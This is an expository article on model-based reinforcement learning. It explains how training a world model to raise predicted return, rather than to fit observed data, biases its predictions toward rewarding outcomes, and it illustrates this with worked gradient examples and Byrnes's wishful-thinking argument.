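# Predictive Losses and Return-Maximizing Gradients in Learned World Models

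## A learned model, a reward and two kinds of training signal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action in a given state. The agent can then try actions in the model before taking them in the world. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) as an influential early design of this kind.

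One way a world model can fail is wishful thinking, in which its training signal biases its predictions toward outcomes that bring more reward. In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in the blog post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* that some training signals encourage this failure and others do not. A designer can fit the model to what the agent has observed, or adjust it to raise the rewards it predicts. The two procedures look alike in code, and telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

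### The parts of the agent

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and 0 otherwise. Its camera observation $o$ is a large grid of pixels. An encoder turns the pixels into a state $s$, a much shorter list of numbers that might capture where the robot stands and what it is carrying. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that encoders are common where observations are complex and high-dimensional. The agent then learns how the encoded states change rather than how every pixel changes. The transition model $p_\phi(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ predicts the reward of a single step. *Bridging Imagination and Reality for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) groups the encoder, transition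 model and reward model as the world model, together with a component that reconstructs the camera image from the state, so that training can compare the encoded state with what the camera recorded.

Two more parts use the model. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ chooses actions, and the value function $\hat v(s)$ estimates the total reward still to come from a state. The value function is easy to confuse with the reward model, but Byrnes gives a reason for having both in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Suppose the value drops sharply in the middle of an imagined sequence. The robot may have just delivered its parcel, so the drop is correct because the reward is now in the past. Or the value estimates may be inconsistent. The agent cannot tell these cases apart without a reward model.

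Byrnes adds the restriction that the agent cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical cases. It learns about rewards only by receiving them, so when the robot imagines a delivery, it has to score that delivery with its own reward model.

The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return. An agent can measure its return by acting and adding up what it receives. It can also predict its return, by running the policy inside the model for $H$ imagined steps and letting the value function stand in for everything after that:

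$$J(p_\phi, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^H\, \hat v(s_H)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over imagined sequences, in which the policy picks each action and the transition model supplies each next state. The encoder and the transition model have parameters $\phi$, and the policy has parameters $\theta$. Hats mark learned estimates, which have their own parameters.

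### Parameters, losses and gradients

A model's parameters are the numbers that training changes, and there are often millions or billions of them. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing at some task. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Changing the parameters by a small step against this gradient lowers the loss, while a small step along the gradient of another quantity, such as return, raises that quantity.

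Most quantities in an agent depend on several sets of parameters, so "the gradient of the return" is incomplete without specifying which parameters will be updated. Programmers control this partly with an operation called stop-gradient. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, defines it as a function that returns its input unchanged but that differentiation treats as a constant. The documentation illustrates it with the function $x^2$, whose slope at $x = 3$ is 6. With a stop-gradient around $x$, the value is still 9, but the computed slope is 0. If the stop-gradient is applied to only one of the two factors in $x \cdot x$, the computed slope is 3. A stop-gradient can therefore let a calculation use a number without passing gradients through it to the parameters that produced it.

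### Two ways to update a model

Model-based agents commonly learn in a loop, which *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) divides into three steps. The agent trains its world model on the data it has collected, improves its policy inside the model ("learning in imagination"), and then acts in the real environment to collect new data. In the first step the update to the model typically looks like this, where $D$ is the record of observed transitions and $\eta$ a small step size:

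$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\, \nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\big[\log p_\phi(s' \mid s, a)\big]$$

The logarithm is 0 if the model gave probability 1 to what happened, about −0.7 if it gave one half, and about −4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Raising the average therefore moves probability toward outcomes the agent has seen, in proportion to how often it has seen them. If the robot drops its parcel on one sharp turn in ten, the average is highest when the model gives a drop on such a turn a probability of one in ten. The negative of this average is a predictive loss, and it does not depend on whether a drop is good or bad for the robot.

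The alternative is to move the same parameters in the direction that raises predicted return:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\, \nabla_\phi\, J(p_\phi, \pi_\theta)$$

The imagined sequences may start from states in the record $D$, but this expression includes no observed outcomes. A drop now matters only because it prevents a delivery.

Ordinary policy learning uses nearly the same formula but updates $\theta$ instead of $\phi$. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) writes the return as a function of both the policy's and the model's parameters, and takes the gradient with respect to the policy's alone. *World-Gymnast* (2026), on training robots, also maximizes return with respect to the policy, after estimating transitions with a video generator and rewards with a vision-language model. In the first paper, the gradient is backpropagated through the model because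 it depends on how the predicted next state changes with the action. This leaves $\phi$ unchanged, and an update is return-maximizing for the model only if it changes $\phi$ to increase return.

The standard recipe trains a model for likelihood and then uses it to pursue reward, but *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that better likelihood does not necessarily mean better control. A designer might therefore use reward to train $\phi$ as well. This can also happen by accident. If the encoder, transition model and policy form one connected network, a program that computes the gradient of $J$ with respect to every parameter will update all of them unless the programmer has put a stop-gradient in the right place.

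### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes, writing about the brain, argued that if looking at beautiful ocean scenes were rewarding and that reward trained the visual system, the system would converge on parsing whatever is in front of it as a beautiful ocean scene. Predictive learning does not create this bias, because its error is the difference between the sensory input the system predicted and the input it received, regardless of how pleasant the prediction was.

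The second advantage he saw in prediction was a more informative signal. A reward is one number, whereas a prediction error covers every dimension of the input and shows the direction of the correction, much as the comment "try shorter paragraphs" helps a student more than "bad essay". Abram Demski makes a related point in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. A learner that predicts gets its gradients "for free", since it can always move toward what it saw, but a learner that acts does not know which of its actions earned the reward or what the other actions would have earned. Demski concludes that learning to act seems to need a predictive part, which must stay "incorruptible" and from which the agent derives the gradients for its actions. He was unhappy with this conclusion because a predictor sealed off from practical concerns cannot concentrate on what is worth predicting.

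The evidence from the brain is less clear than the argument. Byrnes wrote his post after coming across a 2016 paper by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, which reports reward signals even in the primary visual cortex. He went through the studies it cites, in what he called a quick-and-dirty analysis, and was not convinced. In one, macaques looked at dots whose colour determined the size of their reward, and the reward affected neurons in the visual cortex. But the effect appeared about as late as effects of attention do, and it was strong in neurons where the effects of attention were also strong. Byrnes interprets this as reward steering attention, which raises the learning rate, while the visual cortex goes on learning by prediction. He later narrowed his thesis to cover only the direct involvement of reward in low-level sensory processing, and acknowledged an exception further up the visual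 system, in the inferotemporal cortex.

His *Reward Is Not Enough* (June 2021) presents a second thought experiment that separates the consequences more clearly. A designer rebuilds a human brain so that after any bad event, a single gradient edits every synapse to make such events less likely in similar situations. The test subject, Ned, is camping in the outback when he wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards, camping in the outback appeals to him less, as the designer wanted. He is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

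In the notation above, misclassifying the spider is a change to $\phi$. The other two are changes to $\theta$, and shielding the model would not have prevented them, because an agent can learn not to look even when reward does not distort its model.

Scott Alexander retold the argument with lions in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual cortex that learned from reward would stop recognizing lions. Readers objected that being eaten is worse than being frightened, so reward should favour accurate sight. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answered with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. This investor would never be punished for seeing a red arrow as green, yet still sees it as red. He allowed that the visual cortex might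 still learn from reward if no change could make the red arrow look green without impairing the rest of vision.

### The condition for the failure

A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a similar objection, calling the ocean example "a broken implementation of RL" and pointing to Atari-playing agents, which learn to see well from the game score alone. Byrnes agreed that such an implementation would be broken, and said this happens under two conditions. The reward must depend at least partly on the world model's outputs, and training must update that same world model to maximize the reward. The Atari agent doesn't meet the first condition, because its score comes from the game emulator regardless of how the agent interprets the screen.

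Byrnes's better example is a school report card. Opening one and seeing only A+ grades is rewarding. But the brainstem, which on Byrnes's account computes much of the reward, cannot read English, so the reward depends on how the learned model in the cortex interprets the marks. If a reward-maximizing rule also trained that part of the cortex, reading every grade as an A+ would increase the reward. The ocean view does not satisfy his condition. Byrnes thinks the brainstem judges scenery by applying simple innate rules to its own visual input, in which case misreading the view would not increase the reward. He said in the same discussion that he had been wrong to use the ocean view and that the report card would have been a better choice.

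The reward can also depend only partly on the learned model. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes someone who thinks of eating a salty cracker. The reward for that thought combines an expectation of salt, which comes from a learned association, with a signal from the body about whether it is short of salt.

An artificial agent easily meets the first half of the condition. Its predicted return always depends on the model's outputs, since the transition model supplies the states whose rewards $J$ adds up. Whether the agent meets the full condition therefore depends on the second half, which requires training to move $\phi$ along the gradient of $J$.

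A year and a half after publishing the post, Byrnes added a notice at the top warning readers not to assume that he still endorses everything in it. The notice does not list what he no longer endorses. In the comments, he wrote that he would now put things differently, but he still held that a predictive loss trains the model part of the brain and that a reward-maximizing rule applied to the same part would break it.

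Byrnes's position about brains, applied to artificial agents, becomes the testable claim that only return-maximizing gradients produce systematic wishful thinking. Under Byrnes's condition, an update that raises predicted return by changing the model should bias the model's beliefs toward whatever brings reward. A model trained only on predictive losses should still make errors, perhaps large ones, but its training should not bias them toward reward.

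## How to tell whether a learning target is grounded

Testing Byrnes's claim requires a way to sort real training losses. Many of them have the same form, the squared difference between an output and a target, which is the quantity the output should match. The formula looks the same whether the target is a measured reward or a guess the agent made a moment earlier. A target is grounded if data from outside the trained parameters fix it, so that training can lower the loss only by changing the output. Four questions help to decide whether a target is grounded and whether the loss makes good use of it:

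1. Where does the target's information come from?
2. Can the parameters in training move the target?
3. Is the expected loss lowest when the output is true?
4. Could the loss fall while the fit to the data stays the same or gets worse?

| Target | Source | Can training move it? | Lowest at the truth? | Can the loss fall without a better fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed transition | Environment | No, unless a trained encoder produces it | Yes, with a suitable loss | No |
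| Observed reward | Environment | No, unless the reward depends on the trained model | Yes, with a suitable loss | No |
| Full observed return | Environment | Only by changing how the agent acts | Yes, with a suitable loss | No |
| Bootstrapped value | Observed reward plus the agent's estimate | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Target computed inside the model | Model and value function | Yes | Not only there | Yes |
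| The agent's rating of its own output | The agent's judgment | Yes, if training changes the rater or what it rates | No, lowest at the top rating | Yes |

### Observed outcomes and proper scoring rules

When the warehouse robot trains its transition model on recorded trips, the targets come from the environment. The policy affects which transitions the robot records, since a robot that never turns sharply cannot record a drop on a sharp turn. But updating the model cannot change what happened after the actions the robot took.

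The third question depends on the loss as well as the target. Suppose a parcel gets through a busy corridor with true probability 0.2, and the model gives this outcome probability $q$. Log loss is $-\ln q$ when the parcel gets through and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it does not, so the expected loss is

$$L(q) = -0.2 \ln q - 0.8 \ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.2/q + 0.8/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = 0.2$, where the average loss is about 0.500. The average loss rises to 0.592 for an optimistic forecast of 0.4 and to 0.545 for a pessimistic forecast of 0.1.

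Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a rule as proper if forecasting $F$ earns the best expected score when outcomes follow the distribution $F$, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. In their convention, higher scores are better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature uses the opposite sign, which makes a scoring rule a loss.

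Some plausible losses are not proper. One example is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. In the corridor example, the expected value of this loss is $0.2(1-q) + 0.8q = 0.2 + 0.6q$, which is lowest at $q = 0$, so the model learns that parcels never get through. If the true probability were 0.8, the same loss would push $q$ to 1. In both cases the target comes entirely from the environment, but the model learns the wrong probability, which is too low when parcels usually fail to get through and too high when they usually succeed.

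Squared error is the usual choice for numerical targets such as rewards and returns because predicting the mean minimizes its expected value. Expected absolute error is minimized by predicting the median instead. If a delivery brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, the mean is 0.2 but the median is 0, so a robot trained on absolute error would learn to predict a reward of 0.

Two of the table's exceptions concern targets that only appear to come from outside. If the transition model predicts the next encoded state rather than the next camera image, the target comes from the encoder, which may also be training. An encoder that turned every image into the same state would make the next state perfectly predictable, but the model would be useless. Training the agent to reconstruct the image from the state helps prevent this collapse. A parcel scanner at the loading bay gives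 the robot a grounded reward. Byrnes's report card does not, because the reward depends on how the learned model interprets the grades, even though the school sets them.

The full observed return is grounded too, but the agent can't measure it until the trip ends, and it includes the effects of every chance event along the way. Many agents therefore use a target that is available sooner.

### Bootstrapped values

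Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, replaces most of the observed return with the agent's own estimate. After the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it updates its value function as follows:

$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') - \hat v(s)\,\big]$$

The target $r + \gamma \hat v(s')$ is bootstrapped, meaning that it combines an observed reward with an estimate of future return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 in $\hat v(s')$ adds an error of 0.9 to the target. If the target instead includes ten observed rewards before the estimate, an error of 1 in that estimate adds only about 0.35. Grounding is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer can adjust it by changing the number of observed rewards in the target.

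Even one observed reward per update can be enough to ground a learning target. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) starts from a standard result about the Bellman operator, which replaces each value with the average of its bootstrapped target. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, and only the true values stay unchanged. So an agent that stores a separate value for every state, and keeps visiting all of them, gradually replaces its guesses with observed rewards.

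Real agents use neural networks, in which one parameter affects the values of many states, so it matters whether the gradient flows through the target. Most programs apply a stop-gradient to the target. The result is called a semi-gradient update because it leaves out the gradient through the target. *Dual RL* (2023) points out that the target still changes at the next iteration, because the updated parameters produce it.

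Other parameters can also move the target. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how updating the policy changes the action considered at the next state, and therefore the estimate used in the target. The method penalizes the root mean square of this change, so that upward and downward shifts cannot cancel out.

Without the stop-gradient, the program performs a residual update, which lowers the squared difference between $\hat v(s)$ and its target by changing both.

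### When the gradient reaches the target

Suppose a robot starts every trip in state A, the entrance to a corridor. Half the time the corridor is blocked, and the trip ends with a reward of 0. Otherwise the robot reaches state B, the loading bay, where it always delivers its parcel for a reward of 1. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 for A and 1 for B.

Suppose the agent already has these values, and the robot gets from A to B. The target for A is then 1, which is 0.5 more than the estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the semi-gradient update raises A's value to 0.55, and blocked trips later bring it back down. The residual update also lowers B's value to 0.95, although the robot has learned nothing new about the loading bay. Deliveries push B's value up again, and over many trips the residual updates settle where the expected squared error is lowest:

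$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v_B - v_A)^2 + (1 - v_B)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_A^2$$

The loss is lowest at $v_A = 1/3$ and $v_B = 2/3$, where it is 1/6, compared with 1/4 at the true values. Training can therefore cut the loss by a third while making both estimates worse.

The residual update flattens the differences between successive estimates, and whether this makes them too low or too high depends on the environment. Both estimates are too low here, but if arriving at B led to a crash with a reward of −1, they would settle at −1/3 and −2/3, and both would be too high.

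The problem is that the loss squares the error of each sampled outcome separately. It should average the error over the possible next states before squaring, but an unbiased estimate of that loss's gradient needs two independent samples of what follows the same state, and a robot in a real corridor gets only one. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes that this "double-sampling issue" disappears in deterministic environments, where a second sample would match the first. But an encoder can bring the problem back. Suppose clear and blocked corridors look different and each has a fixed outcome, but the encoder maps both entrances to the same state A. The environment is now deterministic, yet the loss is still the formula above, and the estimates again settle at 1/3 and 2/3.

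Value estimates can be far from the true values even when their Bellman error is small. The Bellman error at a state equals the value error there minus $\gamma$ times the average value error at the next state, so errors with the same sign partly cancel. With $\gamma = 0.9$, values that are 10 too high everywhere produce a Bellman error of only 1, while values that are alternately 1 too high and 1 too low along a path produce a Bellman error of magnitude 1.9. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that even a lower absolute Bellman error at every state and action does not guarantee a lower value error at any of them.

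Semi-gradient updates can fail where residual updates succeed. Suppose a single parameter $w$ sets the values of two other states, $w$ for C and $2w$ for D. C always leads to D and no reward ever follows, so both true values are 0. The record contains many moves from C to D but nothing after D. With $w = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for C is 18. A semi-gradient update with a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ to 10.8, which raises the next target to 19.4. After 50 updates, $w$ is above 450. The residual update accounts for how changing $w$ changes the target, and it brings $w$ down to the correct value of 0.

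This runaway growth comes from the update amplifying the agent's initial belief, not from wishful thinking. If $w$ starts at −10, it falls below −450.

### Target networks

Many agents steady their targets with a delayed copy of the value network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this for the deep Q-network, which estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. If $w$ now stands for all the network's parameters and $w^-$ for the delayed copy, the target is

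$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; w^-)$$

The program copies $w$ into $w^-$ every fixed number of steps. Between copies, the target for a recorded transition does not change, although taking the maximum over estimates still introduces bias. According to *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), target networks are a core component of most popular reinforcement learning algorithms, but older copies give steadier targets based on less recent information. The paper proposes prioritizing updates on which the current network and the copy agree.

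A target network is a delayed copy of the agent's own value estimator, so the targets it produces are still partly the agent's own guesses. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which deals with inferring rewards from recorded behaviour, argues that target networks stabilize training but do not change the solution it converges to. It recommends minimizing the Bellman residual instead of bootstrapping, with a correction for the sampling bias.

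Fellows and colleagues found that target networks bring no improvement in the long run if the step size shrinks toward zero. With constant step sizes, which are common in practice, target networks can make training converge where ordinary TD learning diverges, but this requires a well-chosen interval between copies and sometimes an extra term that restrains the parameters. In the example of C and D, the delayed copy alone does not help, because between copies training moves $w$ toward 1.8 times its old value, and the next round starts from there.

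### Targets computed inside the model

A bootstrapped target includes at least one observed reward, but when an agent trains in imagination, even that reward comes from the model. Dyna treats the model as fixed and trains the value function to match it, so the values are only as well grounded as the model. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) also uses imagined targets to train the model itself.

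The researchers start from the fact that the true model and the true value function agree, meaning that the value of each state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Training a learned model and value function to agree might therefore make better use of scarce data. But the two can agree and still be wrong, since a model that predicts zero reward everywhere agrees perfectly with a value function that is zero everywhere. The researchers therefore added their self-consistency loss to a grounded loss, which compares predictions with real experience. In their larger experiments, even the grounded loss is only partly grounded, because its reward targets are observed rewards but its value targets combine observed rewards with bootstrapped estimates.

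The most obvious self-consistency loss is the residual version, which adds up squared disagreements along an imagined sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{residual}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(\hat v(s_k) - y_k\big)^2\right], \qquad y_k = \gamma\,\hat v(s_{k+1}) + \hat r(s_k, a_k)$$

Here the reward model, transition model and value function can all change to make $\hat v(s_k)$ agree with its target $y_k$. The direct version puts a stop-gradient around $y_k$ and changes only $\hat v(s_k)$. This never changes the reward model, but it still trains the transition model, because after the first imagined step the transition model produces $s_k$, and the gradient reaches its parameters through that state. The reverse version puts the stop-gradient around $\hat v(s_k)$ and adjusts the predicted reward and what follows to match it.

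The first experiments compared these losses in small random environments with 20 states and 4 actions, using 30 random seeds for each method. Some models were fitted to observed transitions, and others were value-equivalent, meaning they only need to get values right. When the task was to estimate the value of a random policy, Dyna learned faster than an agent without a model, and the direct version learned faster still with both kinds of model. The residual version was ineffective, and the reverse version was harmful. When the agents also chose their own actions, the differences were smaller. The direct version still finished best, but the other two were competitive.

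The next experiments used Muesli, an agent with neural networks and a value-equivalent model, on five Atari games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with five seeds each. Dyna, which had worked well in the small environments, consistently made performance worse. The residual version also did badly, and its performance dropped more sharply than before. The direct version needed less data than the baseline in all but one environment, and the reverse version helped in several.

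Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the residual version failed because the model drifted toward trivial agreement and did worse on the grounded loss. Both versions with a stop-gradient did much better, which fits this explanation. But game scores do not show what the failed models predicted, so the drift remains a conjecture.

In a larger test on 57 Atari games, the direct version modestly improved the median score relative to human players. It also did better than the baseline at 9×9 Go against the program Pachi, with and without a tree search over possible moves.

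Further experiments indicate that the method depends on its grounded part. Performance fell once the imagined sequences ran longer than about five steps, which was also how far ahead the grounded loss had trained the model to predict. In the small environments, adding noise to the initial reward model hurt self-consistency training more than it hurt Dyna. A bad reward model corrupts only the values in Dyna, but in self-consistency training it also corrupts the transition model, which can then make the values worse.

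Performance was considerably worse when the imagined sequences repeated the actions the agent had taken than when the policy chose new ones, so staying close to the data was not enough either. Imagining new actions seems to help because it spreads grounded information to sequences the agent has never tried, though errors spread the same way.

### Which way an ungrounded target errs

These experiments do not show whether the errors favoured high reward, because the researchers measured only the absolute size of value errors. The residual formula, however, shows that very different predictions can satisfy the self-consistency loss equally well. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is zero if reward and value are both 0 everywhere, if they are 1 and 10 everywhere (since $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$), or if they are −1 and −10 everywhere. Which of these solutions the model moves towards depends on where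 training starts and how strongly the grounded loss corrects it. An ungrounded target can therefore be badly wrong without being biased towards high reward.

An agent's rating of its own output is an ungrounded target, because training on it lowers the loss whenever the rating goes up. Predicted return is such a rating. If training can change the world model to raise predicted return, a model that predicts a reward of 1 everywhere scores better than one that predicts 0, whatever the robot has observed. A language model that grades its own answers can have a similar problem. Freezing the grader does not ground the target. Even if the robot's reward model and value function stay fixed, an update to the transition model can raise predicted return by making it predict that the robot will reach states with high predicted reward or value.

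## What a return-maximizing gradient does to a model

If training can change the robot's transition model to raise predicted return, the gradient of $J$ with respect to the model's parameters $\phi$ determines which predictions change and by how much.

### The gradient, step by step

Let $\tau$ be an imagined sequence of states and actions, and let $R(\tau)$ be the return that the agent's reward model and value function assign to it. The probability of the sequence is a product of the policy's choices and the model's predictions:

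$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Predicted return is the sum of $p(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all sequences. Suppose for now that the starting states, reward model and value function stay fixed, so that $\phi$ affects $J$ only through the probabilities. There are far too many sequences to list, so a program has to estimate the gradient by averaging over samples. The log-derivative trick makes this possible. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so $\nabla_\phi\, p(\tau) = p(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log p(\tau)$, and therefore

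$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi\, p(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log p(\tau)\big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the policy do not contain $\phi$, so they drop out:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ instead removes the model's terms and keeps the policy's:

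$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This second formula is the policy gradient, a standard way to train an agent's actions. It makes the actions in high-return imagined sequences more likely, while the formula for $\phi$ makes the outcomes in those sequences more likely. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) gives the two formulas side by side and uses both.

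*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) makes the correspondence exact by describing the transition model as a policy in a larger problem, where each "state" is the agent's state and action, and each "action" is a reward and a next state. The update therefore treats outcomes as choices. The robot can choose whether to turn sharply but not whether the parcel then falls, yet the policy and model gradients adjust the two probabilities by the same rule.

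*Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) studies environments that someone can partly configure, such as a car whose driver can fit different tyres. Choosing transition probabilities for their return makes sense there because the new configuration changes what happens, whereas changing a world model changes only what the agent predicts.

Another form of the gradient shows which outcomes gain probability. Because probabilities must sum to 1, $\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi$ averages to zero over the model's own predictions, a property that *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives. Training a model on outcomes it has imagined would thus, on average, leave it unchanged if returns did not weight them. It also means that subtracting a baseline, a number that does not depend on the outcome, leaves the average gradient the same. Rigter and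 colleagues subtract $Q(s,a)$, the return the model predicts on average after action $a$, so each outcome's weight becomes

$$r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') - Q(s,a)$$

Metelli and colleagues call this quantity the model advantage. It is positive for next states that are better than the model's average prediction and negative for those that are worse, so the gradient moves probability from the worse states to the better ones.

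### The pathwise version

When states are continuous, a program can often compute the gradient by another route. It writes the next state as $s_{t+1} = f_\phi(s_t, a_t, \varepsilon_t)$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise that does not depend on $\phi$. Predicted return then becomes an ordinary function of $\phi$, and the program can backpropagate through the imagined states. For a single imagined step, this gives

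$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\gamma\,\frac{\partial \hat v}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial f_\phi}{\partial \phi}\right]$$

The first derivative gives the direction in which to change the next state to raise its estimated value, and the second gives the effect of $\phi$ on that state. Over several steps, changing one imagined state also changes the later ones.

Suppose the robot is 30 metres from the loading bay, and its model predicts that each command moves it $k$ metres. The value of a state is minus the remaining distance, with no other rewards and no discounting. After five imagined commands the predicted return is $5k - 30$, so its gradient with respect to $k$ is 5, and training raises the predicted speed. If the true speed in the data is 1, a designer might add a squared-error term and maximize $\alpha \cdot 5k - (k-1)^2$, where the optimism weight $\alpha$ sets the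 weight of predicted return relative to the squared error. The solution is $k = 1 + 2.5\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the model predicts 1.25 metres per command. Imagining ten commands instead of five doubles the error, because the same parameter raises the return at every step.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, deliberately use a pathwise gradient. Their agents plan toward a goal image by comparing imagined states with the encoded goal. After each move, training adjusts the model to fit recent transitions and to bring the imagined states closer to the goal, while the imagined actions stay fixed. Compared with a model adapted by prediction alone, this model predicted that its chosen plan would close more of the remaining distance in both tasks where the researchers examined predictions. These more optimistic predictions were not always wrong,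 and in one task the model was also more accurate about a successful route that the agent had never taken.

Their method sends the planning gradient only to the part of the model that predicts the next state, even when the encoder is also training. If the encoder received this gradient, it could raise predicted return by representing the current camera image as a better state than the real one. This would be the machine version of Byrnes's report card example, in which reading every grade as an A+ is rewarded.

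*Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes that the pathwise version does not work directly with discrete random variables, which have no pathwise derivative, although approximations such as the Gumbel-softmax replace them with smooth ones. The log-derivative version handles discrete outcomes and uses the returns without differentiating them. Its estimates are usually noisier, but *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that pathwise estimates can also be very noisy when the return changes abruptly with the state. Where both versions are valid, they estimate the same gradient, so switching from one to the other does not remove the bias.

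### A gamble worked through

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option with a reward of 0.3 or a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with true probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 0.2, so the agent should choose the safe option. Let $q$ be the probability of winning in the agent's model, and suppose the agent takes the gamble in every imagined rollout used for training. The predicted return is then $q$, and its gradient with respect to $q$ is 1, regardless of the data.

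The log-derivative formula estimates the same gradient from samples. At $q = 0.2$, an imagined win contributes $1/0.2 = 5$ and an imagined loss contributes 0, for an average of 1. With a baseline of 0.2, a win contributes 4 and a loss contributes 0.25. The average is still 1, but the estimates vary less. Imagined losses now raise $q$ too, because a loss has a below-average return and the update makes it less likely.

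On its own, this gradient pushes $q$ to 1. Now suppose the model must also fit data in which the gamble wins a fifth of the time, so that training maximizes

$$\alpha q + 0.2\log q + 0.8\log(1-q)$$

The slope is zero where $\alpha + 0.2/q - 0.8/(1-q) = 0$. Multiplying by $q(1-q)$ and rearranging gives

$$q - 0.2 = \alpha\, q(1-q)$$

The left side is the bias, and the right side is the optimism weight times the variance of the payoff under the model. Solving this quadratic equation for different weights gives the following results:

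| Optimism weight $\alpha$ | Model's win probability $q$ | Average log loss | Agent's choice | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | Safe | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.501 | Safe | 0.3 |
| about 0.48 | 0.300 | 0.526 | Indifferent | 0.3 or 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.635 | Gamble | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.922 | 2.054 | Gamble | 0.2 |

The agent switches to the gamble when $q$ passes 0.3, which happens at $\alpha = 0.1/(0.3 \times 0.7)$, or about 0.48. The switch reduces the agent's reward by a third, but the log loss has risen by only 0.026 at that point, so someone monitoring average prediction error might not notice the change.

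Any positive $\alpha$ moves $q$ above 0.2. Raising $q$ from 0.20 to 0.21 increases the log loss by only about 0.0003, because the loss is flat at its minimum, while predicted return rises by 0.01. Even with $\alpha = 0.1$, the weighted gain is about three times the increase in loss. Economic models of human belief have the same asymmetry. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) assume that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes but make worse decisions when their beliefs are wrong. A small optimistic bias then typically produces a first-order gain in anticipation and only a second-order loss in realized outcomes. In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy model people who interpret signals to maximize expected utility minus a penalty for distorting their beliefs. The gamble objective has the same structure, with the log loss as the penalty.

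With more than two outcomes, let $u_i$ be the value of outcome $i$, $p_i^*$ its frequency in the data, $p_i$ its probability in the model, and $\bar u$ the model's average value. If the model can set each probability freely and the values stay fixed, the solution for the outcomes it keeps possible satisfies

$$p_i - p_i^* = \alpha\, p_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

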